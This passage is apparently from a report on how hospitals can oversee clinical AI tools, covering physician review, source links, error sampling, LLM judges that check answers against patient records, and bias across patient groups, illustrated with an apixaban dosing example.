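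Asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation seems to reduce over-reliance without eliminating it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research that found such a reduction. But the physicians who used CORA also answered first, and they still gave up about a third of their correct judgments when CORA was wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found the opposite problem in pathologists, who were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the suggestions were right.

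Asking doctors to write down their own judgment first would be a nuisance for most literature questions, and a doctor who asks about an unfamiliar drug may not have one. The request is more reasonable for tier 3 uses. For the 82-year-old woman, a doctor could write "2.5 mg, because of age and weight" in a few seconds, and an answer of 5 mg from the model would then stand out.

### Live supervision and delayed sign-off

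In the strictest form of review, a physician watches the system work. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tried this at a Boston clinic with AMIE, a Google system, in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. AMIE took histories from 100 real patients by text chat before their urgent care appointments and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. A physician watched each chat by screen share, with instructions to stop it if there was a risk of harm to the patient or others, if the chat caused serious distress, if there was potential clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. The physician then spoke to the patient and corrected any errors.

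The supervisors did not have to stop any of the 100 chats, but the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as 3% (the one-sided 95% limit). The study also excluded patients with mental health complaints or a known pregnancy. Because each chat occupied a physician from start to finish, live supervision is more practical for a first trial than for routine care.

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe a less demanding arrangement at the telehealth company Alan, where a general practitioner must rate every reply from a chat agent within 15 minutes. They instead propose delayed sign-off, in which a doctor reviews the AI's finished work later, but before the patient receives any diagnosis or treatment advice.

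One study tested physician review of AI-led intake in 60 simulated scenarios with patient actors. A version of AMIE took a history without giving individual advice, then drafted a clinical note and a message to the patient. An experienced primary care physician could edit both, then either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation. For comparison, early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same intake work.

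The reviewing physicians approved AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Reviewing took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. Independent physicians also rated the final results higher for AMIE than for either human group.

It is less clear that the review improved AMIE's work. The edits made the diagnoses better in 4 of the 60 scenarios and worse in 13. In 43.3% of scenarios, the independent physicians judged that the reviewer had not edited the patient message appropriately. Some of this may be a statistical effect, because drafts that start with high ratings have more room to fall than to rise. The reviewers also consistently corrected invented details and often added advice to seek more urgent care. The ratings may not have captured the value of those changes.

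Reviewers found the work mentally demanding, and some said in interviews that they wanted an easier way to contact the patient. The reviewers had no special training for the task. All the authors worked for Google or its parent company. Neither AMIE study tested answers with citations.

A hospital that adopts delayed sign-off should probably give reviewers a short list of things to verify, such as the dose, allergies and urgency, instead of letting them edit freely. It can also save the original and edited versions and have another clinician compare a blinded sample. If the edited versions are no better, the sign-off takes up reviewers' time without making patients safer.

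### What the screen can do

The most obvious improvement to the screen is to link each claim to its exact passage. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, let 46 clinicians and medical students click on any sentence of a summary to see the matching line in a fictional patient's chart. The participants gave the interface an average usability score of 86 out of 100, but the study did not measure whether they caught more errors.

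The links also call for caution because the software matched sentences by cosine similarity and classed any match at 0.70 or above as verified. A summary that gives 5 mg could easily pass when the source gives 2.5 mg, because the sentences are otherwise almost the same. These links take the reader to the right place in the source, but they shouldn't be marked as verified.

In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) measured physicians' performance as well as their opinions. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight real heart failure patients, sometimes with only the record and sometimes with an AI summary that listed its source notes. They averaged 86.7% accuracy and 9.45 minutes with the summary, and 88.1% and 10.30 minutes without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

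When physicians had the summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of questions, but for 51.7% of those about diuretic doses and 27.6% of those about reasons not to give ACE inhibitors, a common group of heart drugs. They seem to have checked more often where a mistake could be dangerous or where the summary was less useful. Some disliked scrolling to the bottom for the references and asked for sources that appear when they hover over a claim.

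Showing reviewers more detailed evidence does not necessarily change what they do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that marks unsupported claims and shows what an answer left out of its sources. Twenty-six NASA researchers used it to edit AI-written text about scientific papers. Their trust in the model was 3.68 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.22 when they used ordinary citations, but they left just as much of its text unchanged. They also found the display harder to use. The participants were not clinicians, but a hurried doctor could well react the same way.

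The case for the other measures rests on less evidence:

- Source dates would expose the old weight in the apixaban case. Verma and colleagues included dates in their references but did not test them separately.
- Visible conflicts would let the doctor see both weights, 58 kg and 64 kg, with their dates. Verma and colleagues' physicians found 62.1% of the summaries effective at bringing out ambiguous or inconsistent information.
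- Refusal prevents a guess when evidence is missing. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite an experiment in which withholding direct answers reduced over-reliance, but such measures often cost time. A refusal is more useful if it leads somewhere. Vedadi and colleagues describe ASHABot, an assistant for community health workers in India, which sends questions it cannot answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply.
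- Warnings can direct attention to high-risk answers. Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, propose compulsory review when medication instructions contradict the recorded dose, timing or route, or omit a known safety warning. They have not tested the rules with users.

Warnings must be rare enough for people to take them seriously. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an aid. Kenyan clinical officers fully followed only about a fifth of AI Consult's red alerts, although most of the advice was sound.

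### Checking one dosing answer

Suppose the system recommends apixaban 5 mg twice a day for the 82-year-old woman. It cites the drug label and a clinic letter that gives her weight as 64 kg. A doctor could check the answer in seven steps:

1. Open the label and find the passage. A plausible summary is not enough. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, GPT's draft guideline updates used the wrong study data in 15 places and cited 12 studies that did not exist.
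2. Confirm the population. The passage should be about atrial fibrillation, not clots in the leg.
3. Read the dose and its conditions word for word, including how many of the three criteria lower it.
4. Check the date of each source. The label is current, but the letter is a year old.
5. Look for what is missing. The answer does not mention her heart valves, her other drugs or any newer weight.
6. Compare the answer with her record. Her latest weight is 58 kg, so she meets two criteria and needs 2.5 mg. She has no mechanical valve and takes no interacting drugs.
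7. Consult a second source, such as the pharmacist. A second AI answer based on the same letter would not be independent.

A doctor who stopped after step 3 would have confirmed the wrong dose, because 5 mg is correct for a woman of her age who weighs 64 kg and has normal creatinine. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* has a similar example from simulated records. An AI summary attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medication to worsening control. A clinician who read the full record found that the patient had simply tolerated the lower dose, and that the repeat blood test had not yet been done.

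No trial has tested this routine, and it will often take more than two minutes. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make pathologists follow wrong AI output more often, but it made their estimates less accurate when they did.

### Reviewing every answer or a selection

Even at two minutes each, reviewing 10,000 answers takes one clinician about 333 hours, or more than eight weeks of full-time work. At six minutes each, it takes 1,000 hours.

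Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, argue that reviewing everything can make a system less safe. They cite research in which motivated people struggled to stay alert for rare events for more than 30 minutes. Their evidence comes from 352,649 conversations with a coaching tool run by Grow Therapy, where several of them work. Clinicians there prioritize conversations with safety alerts and look more often at those that are unusually long or have low automated scores. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations.

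In the earlier example, 4% of the 10,000 answers contain material errors, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see. Suppose that automated checks flag 1,000 answers, which include 70% of the errors. Real checks may flag a much larger or smaller share of the errors.

| Plan | Answers reviewed | Hours | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 10,000 | 333 | 240 |
| Flagged answers | 1,000 | 33 | 168 |
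| Flagged answers and 300 random others | 1,300 | 43 | 170 |

Selective review catches 70% as many errors as full review in a tenth of the time. If tiredness reduced the catch rate for full review below 42%, it would catch fewer errors than selective review. But with selective review, 120 errors remain among the 9,000 unflagged answers, and reviewers find only two or three of them in the random sample.

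The main objection to selecting answers by rule is that rules are written for faults somebody has already thought of. Random samples reliably include unexpected faults only if those faults are fairly common. If a fault affects 1% of answers, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one case. If it affects one answer in 1,000, the chance is only 26%, and raising it to 95% would require reviewing about 3,000 answers, which would take 100 hours. In a full review, reviewers would see about ten cases of the rarer fault. Even if they caught only one in five, they would have an 89% chance of catching at least one.

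The objection is sound for rare faults, and it matters most where a single error could be fatal. A sensible compromise is to review every answer in the highest-risk uses and a selection of the rest. If 500 of the 10,000 answers were in tier 3, reviewing them at five minutes each would take 42 hours. Adding the flagged answers and the random sample brings the total to 85 hours, about a quarter of the time for full review. Users would still check every answer they act on.

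Reviewers who read beyond the alerts can find faults in the alerts themselves. Grow Therapy's reviewers found that the safety system was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services, and the company changed its alert thresholds in response. They also noticed that the coach too readily took clients' side in conflicts with other people.

### Loss of skill

Every form of review depends on clinicians' ability to recognise a wrong answer, which regular use of AI might weaken. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes Budzyń and colleagues' study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In procedures done without AI, the endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their centres introduced AI and 22.4% in the three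 months after. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or the season could explain some of the drop.

A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced endoscopists found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of procedures in the three phases. The rate for inexperienced endoscopists rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for patient differences, their final rate was no different from their starting rate, so they had neither lost skill nor clearly learned from the AI. The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss, and three of the inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer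 procedures in the last phase.

Spotting polyps also differs from checking a written answer, and aviation may be a closer comparison. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their situational awareness and their ability to diagnose failures. A similar change in medicine would leave doctors able to find a dose in a label but less likely to notice when an answer is wrong.

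In *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025), Kellogg, Ye and colleagues propose that professionals regularly practise high-impact tasks without AI. They point out that a hospital whose staff have lost their skills cannot easily switch off a failing system. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), radiation oncology staff said they had become slower at planning treatment without AI, and one doctor chose to make at least one plan a week without it to keep in practice.

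Nobody seems to have tested whether such practice preserves the ability to catch errors, but trying it would take little time. In Duke's trial, chart tasks took about four minutes longer without Scout, so one unaided task a week would add roughly three hours a year to each clinician's work. Practice should include the skills that review requires, such as working out a dose from the label and the chart. Hospitals could also track the accuracy of the first judgments that clinicians record for tier 3 uses to see whether unaided performance was declining.

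## Checking live answers for unsupported and unsafe claims

Clinician review can stop an error before it reaches a patient, but it doesn't measure how often the system is wrong, because clinicians miss some errors and rarely record the ones they catch. To estimate the error rate, the hospital needs an expert audit, in which qualified reviewers compare a sample of the answers clinicians received with the source material.

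### One claim at a time

A long answer is often partly right and partly wrong, so a single mark for the whole answer hides a lot. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split each answer into short statements that contain one fact each. Sentences written by ChatGPT contained an average of 4.4 facts, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. The score is the share of facts that a chosen source supports:

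FActScore = supported facts ÷ all facts in the answer

Min and colleagues developed the method on biographies, which they checked against Wikipedia. They assumed that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Patient records often break all three assumptions.

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to those records. The software turns the answer and the patient's notes into short statements. For each statement in the answer, it retrieves up to 50 relevant statements from the notes. An LLM judge then compares them and labels the answer's statement "supported", "not supported" (contradicted or only partly supported) or "not addressed".

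A hospital can follow the same procedure with human reviewers, an LLM judge or both:

1. **Sample live answers.** Keep the question, the answer and a copy of the record as it stood at the time. A note added the next day could make a wrong answer look right.
2. **Split each answer into single claims.** Software can make mistakes here. One summary listed several tests and then several findings, and VeriFact produced the claim that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eye.
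3. **Find the relevant source text.** Search the whole record, because a reviewer who reads only the passages the system retrieved will miss whatever the system missed.
4. **Label each claim** as supported, absent from the source or contradicted by it.
5. **Grade the possible harm** of every absent or contradicted claim.

Suppose a record system makes four claims about the 82-year-old woman on apixaban:

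| Claim | Source text | Label | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has atrial fibrillation | A cardiology letter confirms it | Supported | None |
| Her family doctor started apixaban | The letter says the cardiologist did | Contradicted | None |
| She has never had a serious bleed | Nothing in the record either way | Absent | Severe, if she has had one |
| Her latest weight is 64 kg | An old clinic letter gives 64 kg, a newer nursing note 58 kg | Contradicted | Severe, because she could get double the right dose |

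The FActScore is 25%. If the system named the right prescriber, the score would double to 50%, and the woman would be no safer.

The label for her weight depends on step 3. A reviewer who finds only the clinic letter will mark the claim as supported. In Chung and colleagues' tests, the number of retrieved statements affected accuracy more than any other setting. With dense retrieval, agreement with clinicians, measured by Gwet's AC1 (where 1 is perfect), rose from 0.58 with five statements to 0.91 with 50. But adding dates to the statements made little difference, so the researchers suspected that the judge made little use of time. Even if the judge retrieves both weights, it may not rely on the newer one.

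### Unsupported claims in ChatEHR

Stanford used a version of VeriFact to monitor ChatEHR after its launch. Shah and colleagues sampled 10% of conversations from 9 September to 1 December 2025. The sample contained 2,387 answers, and they checked the 719 that were summaries. On average, a summary contained 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies, or 2.33 unsupported claims in total.

Half of the summaries contained at most one unsupported claim, so the other half must have averaged about four. If the sample was typical, ChatEHR generated about 7,100 summaries in those 12 weeks, containing about 16,500 unsupported claims.

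The team had also checked 447 summaries from July 2025, during the pilot, and found an average of 2.49 unsupported claims. When they reviewed the errors by hand, four types were common:

- events in the wrong order
- confused numbers, such as laboratory values or vital signs
- an action attributed to the wrong person
- a wrong inference about the overall plan, such as taking tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem

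Some of these errors matter more than others. Naming the wrong doctor in a summary seldom affects treatment, but if the summary puts a rash before the first dose of an antibiotic instead of after it, a doctor may overlook an allergy.

The average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary is hard to interpret without knowing how many claims the summaries made. Shah and colleagues have no total because ChatEHR's pipeline divides each summary into 500-character chunks, not single claims. Duke's hand check of Scout found an average of 37 claims per summary. In a summary of that size, 2.33 unsupported claims would be 6% of the total, but in one with 15 claims they would be 16%.

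Some of the flagged claims may also be sound. ChatEHR's judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is instructed to count a fact as unsupported if it can be inferred only with outside knowledge. A strict judge could therefore flag "she takes an anticoagulant" when the record lists only apixaban. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) warns that prompts which treat every claim without a direct source as a hallucination will flag legitimate medical inferences and inflate the error rate.

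The judge may have missed other errors. Shah and colleagues do not report how often its labels matched clinicians' labels. VeriFact's published accuracy may not hold for Stanford's version, which changed the judge, search model, text splitting and prompts. The judge did not check the 1,668 sampled answers that were not summaries, including replies to direct questions about a patient.

Rates from different hospitals are difficult to compare. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026) reviewed 21 sources, only five of them empirical studies, and found no agreed definition of hallucination. Duke's hand check of Scout found about half as many unsupported claims per output as the check of ChatEHR, but Duke checked only five outputs, and a model did the ChatEHR check.

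### What the count leaves out

A claim count covers only what the answer contains, so it misses a penicillin allergy that a summary leaves out. Omissions can even improve the result, because a shorter summary has fewer chances to be wrong. Min and colleagues point out that a model can raise its FActScore by giving fewer facts or declining more questions.

Omissions are common enough to need their own check. Heydari and Alavi describe a test of eight AI systems on four pharmacy cases, in which 75% of the systems missed contraindications (reasons not to give a drug). Before release, experts can list the essential facts for each test question, but nobody has such a list for a live answer. A hospital could instead give reviewers a short, fixed list of facts to check for each use. For chart summaries, it might include allergies, anticoagulants, implanted devices and pending test results. Reviewers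 would look these up in the record before checking whether the summary mentions them.

Errors in the record are harder to find. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that VeriFact treats everything in the notes as true. A mistake can remain in earlier notes even after a clinician has corrected it. If a note wrongly lists a drug the woman stopped taking last year, a summary that repeats the error will pass. Where an error would be most dangerous, reviewers could check the facts against a source outside the notes, such as the pharmacy's dispensing history.

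When a literature system answers a question, reviewers have to check that each cited article exists, supports the claim, and applies to the patient in the question. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked whether the cited articles existed for all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence gave in answer to 150 prompts. They confirmed no fabricated references and found attribution errors in three abstracts, but did not test whether the articles supported the claims.

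### Grading harm

*UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, 2026) reports that Jessica Bergsbaken and fellow pharmacists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison found that OpenEvidence recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart drug. When asked about managing a miscarriage, it summarised research that did not apply. Lotan and colleagues did not look for problems of this kind.

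Their paper, in the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy*, combines a literature review with a set of specific drug questions, according to a notice from Wisconsin's health librarians (WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026)). The questions were not a random sample of what clinicians ask, so the results show that such errors occur but not how often. The librarians add that earlier research had largely overlooked errors in how the tool summarises its sources.

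A claim count would treat the two errors alike, or might miss one. A reviewer who checked the heart-drug dose against the drug's label would see that it was too high. But a summary of the wrong research can match its source sentence by sentence, so a reviewer could label every claim "supported".

ChatEHR's judge uses a five-level scale for the worst harm that an unedited summary could cause:

| Level | Possible harm |
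|---|---|
| 1 | No clinically meaningful error |
| 2 | Mild: minimal symptoms, or only extra treatment, monitoring or time in hospital |
| 3 | Moderate: some loss of function or quality of life |
| 4 | Severe: substantial loss of function or quality of life |
| 5 | Death |

On this scale, a dangerously high dose of a heart drug would probably be level 4 or 5. The grade for the miscarriage answer depends on how a doctor would act on it. It would be level 2 if the patient needed one more clinic visit, but could be level 4 or 5 if the answer delayed treatment for heavy bleeding. Two clinicians should grade such cases separately, because they may imagine different consequences.

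The scale measures how bad the outcome could be, not how likely it is. A tenfold overdose might never reach a patient because any pharmacist would question it, while a doubled dose of apixaban looks ordinary and could go unnoticed. Reviewers can record a second grade for how likely a clinician would be to act on the error. A single combined grade would hide whether an error was deadly but unlikely to be acted on, or mild but likely to be.

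ChatEHR's judge also grades harm without seeing the patient's chart, using only the summary and a short explanation of each unsupported claim. If the summary doesn't mention apixaban, its grade can't reflect that a wrong weight could double the dose. Shah and colleagues give the harm scale but don't report how many summaries fell into each level, so the harm from the 2.33 unsupported claims per summary is unknown.

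### How well LLM judges agree with clinicians

Hospitals use LLM judges because checking by hand is slow. For Chung and colleagues, 25 clinicians spent a total of 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements. Three clinicians labelled each statement, so each label took about 2.4 minutes. At that speed, one reviewer would need an hour and a half to check an answer with 37 claims.

The statements came from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays, some written by a model and some by the patients' doctors. On the model's summaries, VeriFact's best agreement with the clinicians' consensus was close to, or higher than, the agreement between individual clinicians:

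| Unit checked | VeriFact and the consensus | Two individual clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |

Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, but their comparison favours the software. They measured how often VeriFact agreed with a consensus of clinicians, and how often individual clinicians agreed with each other. A consensus is easier to agree with because it removes many individual slips. They also tried 72 combinations of settings on the same patients and reported the best result.

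The three clinicians disagreed most about the claims that matter in an audit, those that at least one of them had labelled "not supported". Pairs of clinicians agreed on only 31% to 34% of these claims. When one clinician dissents and the other two agree, one of the three possible pairs matches, or 33%. So a typical "not supported" label probably came from one clinician whom the other two contradicted. A hospital should have a second expert confirm any error before counting it.

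VeriFact also often labeled claims "not supported" when clinicians labeled them "not addressed". If ChatEHR's judge does the same, the total of 2.33 unsupported claims is more reliable than the split between hallucinations and inaccuracies.

Agreement fell to 79.2% for single claims in doctor-written summaries, even with the two negative labels merged. The doctors knew things from the bedside that were not in the available notes. A hospital should therefore audit the model's draft before a doctor edits it, or the judge will flag the doctor's additions.

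A judge can have high overall agreement with experts and still be useless. If 4% of answers contain a material error, a judge that passes every answer agrees with the experts 96% of the time. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites an experiment in which a judge's labels for missing content matched human labels 89% of the time. A judge that never reported an omission would agree just as often if 11% of the answers had one. The hospital therefore needs separate figures for sensitivity, the share of bad answers that the judge flags, and specificity, the share of good answers that it passes.

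*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) compared a judge's safety ratings of 120 answers with those of clinicians. Most clinicians rated 6.7% of the answers as unsafe, while the judge rated 44% as unsafe. The judge flagged every answer that the clinicians considered unsafe, but only 15% of its flags were correct, which implies a specificity of about 60%. Such a judge could help select answers for experts to read, but a hospital that reported its flags as an error rate would overstate the rate of unsafe answers more than sixfold.

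### Shared blind spots

A judge model may miss an error because it would have made the same one. Chung and colleagues used one model, Llama 3.1 70B, to write the summaries, split them into claims and judge them. A model that misreads "at least two of three criteria" as "all three" when writing a summary may well repeat the mistake when checking it. Using a judge from another developer reduces this risk, but models trained on similar text can still make the same mistakes.

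In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that LLM judges often agreed moderately or strongly with experts, though agreement varied widely between tasks. They also list known biases that may lead judges to favour longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, the first of two answers, or the output of related models. To reduce these biases, hospitals can hide which model wrote an answer, randomise the order of the answers and repeat the judgment, but these measures will not help if the judge lacks the information it needs.

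*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested that problem with agents, models that carry out tasks in a patient's record. It planted errors of eight clinical types in copies of correct runs. Judges needed the data that the record system had returned, because some errors did not show in the final answer. The agent's reasoning helped them little, and models specialised in medicine were not necessarily better judges.

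One recommendation is to combine judges with rule-based checks. Apixaban dosing suits such a check because a few lines of code can compare the dose with the patient's age, weight and creatinine. The code applies the rule as written, but its result can still be wrong if the recorded weight is out of date.

### Validating a judge

To validate a judge, experts have to grade a set of answers without seeing its verdicts. The set should exclude any answers the team used to write the judge's prompt, because the prompt may fit those unusually well.

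As in tests of clinicians, planting errors is quicker than collecting natural ones. At an error rate of 4%, experts would have to read about 1,250 answers to find 50 with errors. If the judge catches 40 of 50 planted errors, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 66% to 90%. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the hospital should add every natural error it finds to the test set. It should also report results for dose errors and omissions separately, because a good average could hide a poor result for either.

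Evaluation sets should keep difficult answers. In one round of the evidence-sufficiency study, the researchers dropped 21 of 90 answers because they were cut off or clinicians could not judge them. The dropped answers disproportionately included ones that both of the study's judges had called unsafe, which left few of the cases needed to measure sensitivity. The more conservative judge passed 98% of the safe answers in another set, but that set had only one unsafe answer, so the judge's miss rate on unsafe answers is still unknown.

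### From flags to a true error rate

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and it flags 8% of live answers. Some flags are wrong, and some bad answers have no flag. The hospital can correct for both:

true error rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.75, or 4%. For every 1,000 answers, the numbers are:

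| | Bad answers | Good answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 912 | 920 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Only 32 of the 80 flags (40%) are right, and eight bad answers pass without a flag.

If the system improves and its true error rate falls to 1%, the same judge will flag 5.8% of answers, and only 14% of those flags will be correct. A hospital that tracked only the flag rate would see it fall by about a quarter, although errors had fallen by three quarters. Experts reviewing the flagged answers would see mostly false alarms and might start to dismiss the flags.

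The corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. If the hospital estimated the 95% specificity from 200 good answers, the confidence interval runs from 91.0% to 97.6%, and the true error rate could be anything from zero to about 7%. With 1,000 good answers, the error rate could still be anywhere between 2% and 6%, even if the sensitivity is known exactly.

It is usually better to have experts read all the flagged answers and a random sample of the others. Suppose they confirm 32 of the 80 flags and find three bad answers in 300 unflagged ones. At that 1% rate, about nine of the 920 unflagged answers are bad, so the total is about 41 bad answers per 1,000, or 4.1%, with a 95% range of roughly 3.4% to 5.9%. This takes 380 expert reviews and also tests the judge on natural errors.

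### How many answers to review

Reviewing a sample of answers can miss rare but severe errors. If a share r of answers contains a severe error, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen answers is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3 ÷ n. If reviewers find no severe errors in 300 randomly chosen answers, the true rate could still be about 1%. In a hospital with 10,000 answers a month, that would be about 100 severe errors.

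This calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every severe error they read. If they recognise 80%, the limit rises to 1.25%. The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent, but several answers about one patient may repeat the same outdated body weight. The simplest remedy is to sample at most one answer per patient.

If one severe error turns up in 300 answers, the estimated rate is 0.3%, and the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 1.6%. The hospital should find out the same day whether the answer reached a patient and whether other answers have the same fault, without waiting for a more precise figure.

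### Random sampling and sampling by risk

Reviewing a random sample of answers gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate, but most of the reviewers' time goes to low-risk answers. *Don't stop the heart*, an analysis of how language models dose potassium, notes that even small errors with this common treatment can cause lethal heart rhythms. Answers about potassium, anticoagulants and similarly risky drugs deserve a higher rate of review than other answers.

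Suppose a hospital's model gives 10,000 answers a month, 500 of them about high-risk drugs. Ten of those 500 contain a severe error, as do ten of the other 9,500, so the overall rate is 0.2%. The hospital can review 300 of the 10,000 answers.

| Sample | High-risk answers | Other answers | Severe errors found on average | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15 | 285 | 0.6 | 46% |
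| Weighted towards risk | 200 | 100 | 4.1 | Over 99% |
| High-risk only | 300 | 0 | 6.0 | Over 99% |

The random sample will probably find no severe errors. Reviewing only high-risk answers finds the most severe errors but misses all those in the other group. The weighted sample is a reasonable compromise, as long as the hospital doesn't report its raw result as the error rate. That result, four errors in 300 answers, is 1.3%, nearly seven times the true rate.

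To correct this, the hospital multiplies the rate in each group by that group's share of all answers:

overall rate = 0.05 × (high-risk rate) + 0.95 × (rate in other answers)

If reviewers find four severe errors in the 200 high-risk answers and none in the other 100, the estimate is 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0%, or 0.1%. That is half the true rate, because 100 answers are too few to reveal the rare errors in the larger group, where the rate could still be as high as 3%. A hospital that needs a reliable overall figure should therefore keep a larger random sample and add the high-risk answers to it.

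The hospital should define the high-risk group before it draws the sample, based on the question rather than the answer. A question about a painkiller can produce an answer that wrongly recommends an anticoagulant, so reviewers should also search answers outside this group for high-risk drug names. Mixing the two groups before review also helps, because reviewers may read an answer more strictly if they know it is high-risk.

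## Finding bias across patient groups

An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group of patients. Suppose 5% of a hospital's answers are about patients who need an interpreter. If 12% of those answers contain a material error and 3.6% of the others do, the overall rate is only about 4%.

Hospitals can look for such gaps with a paired demographic test, which changes only the patient's demographic description and checks whether the answer changes. This can show that the description caused the change, but only in test questions. To cover real patients, hospitals can compare error rates between groups in the answers clinicians received in ordinary use, although this subgroup comparison can't explain why the rates differ.

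### Where bias can enter

Some bias comes from the medical literature itself. Trials often exclude pregnant women and recruit few very old people, so a system can cite the best available trial and still have little evidence about a patient from either group. Tu, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ethical Imperatives for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Clinical Nursing* that advice may be less accurate for groups under-represented in the retrieved sources, though they offer no measurements.

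Old guidance can also be biased. Until 2021, a standard US equation for kidney function multiplied the result by about 1.16 for Black patients. A blood test that gave other patients an estimate of 55 gave a Black patient about 64, above the cut-off of 60 that helps define chronic kidney disease. An answer that accurately summarizes a 2015 article may repeat that adjustment.

The retriever can also introduce bias when it chooses among the sources. Portincasa and colleagues cite research in which medical retrievers favoured the dominant corpora, and a mostly English-language corpus will tend to favour the guidelines of English-speaking countries. Demographic words in a question also act as search terms. *Bias Evaluation and Mitigation in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question-Answering Systems* (Ji, Zhang and Wang, 2025) gives two examples. For a question about preventing chest pain in a Hispanic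 woman, the retriever returned a document about male smokers with chronic lung disease. For an Asian non-binary patient with kidney disease, it returned a children's transplant guideline from 2009.

The notes in a record system may themselves be biased. Fairfax and Wilder (2026), in *Race and gender disparities in mental health documentation in primary care*, used patient videos to study how clinicians' notes vary with the patient's race and gender. They point out that models which extract information from notes do not allow for bias introduced when the notes are written. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) tested nine models, without retrieval, on cases of sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia that contained varying amounts of stigmatising language. According to the literature summary in Young and Matthews's *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*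 (2026), such language pushes models towards less aggressive management, and more of it has a stronger effect. Copying between notes makes this worse, because a phrase like "drug-seeking" that clinicians have copied into ten notes has ten chances of reaching the model.

Doctors also add cues through the wording of their questions. "Homeless man with chest pain" and "man with chest pain" produce different searches and prompts, and a doctor may mention housing for one patient but not another.

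Finally, bias can come from associations the model learned in training. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 wrote 36,000 example cases of 18 conditions without retrieval. For most conditions, both models over- or under-represented at least one racial group by more than 20% compared with US statistics, and they typically over-represented Black patients.

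### Which differences medicine warrants

Some differences in advice between patient groups are correct. Being 80 or older is one of the criteria for a lower apixaban dose, and a woman who could be pregnant needs different advice about many drugs. A patient's need for an interpreter should change how the doctor explains a treatment, but not which treatment the doctor offers.

A workable rule is that a difference between answers is warranted if current evidence shows that the patient characteristic changes the benefit or risk of the action in question, in the direction the answer moved. If the characteristic only stands in for something the doctor could ask about or measure, the answer should depend on that instead. For example, homelessness can make follow-up blood tests hard to arrange, so an answer can usefully suggest asking about follow-up, but it shouldn't leave out the drug without telling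 the doctor.

The list of warranted differences should be written before the test, because people can justify almost any difference once they have seen it. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, keep a register that states, for each characteristic and task, which direction of difference is clinically defensible. In a hospital, clinicians in the specialty could draft the list, with a pharmacist for drug questions and patients from the groups concerned. The committee that approves clinical algorithms should settle disputes. The vendor can supply evidence but should not decide, because it would have to fix any difference the committee judges to be bias.

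### Running a paired test

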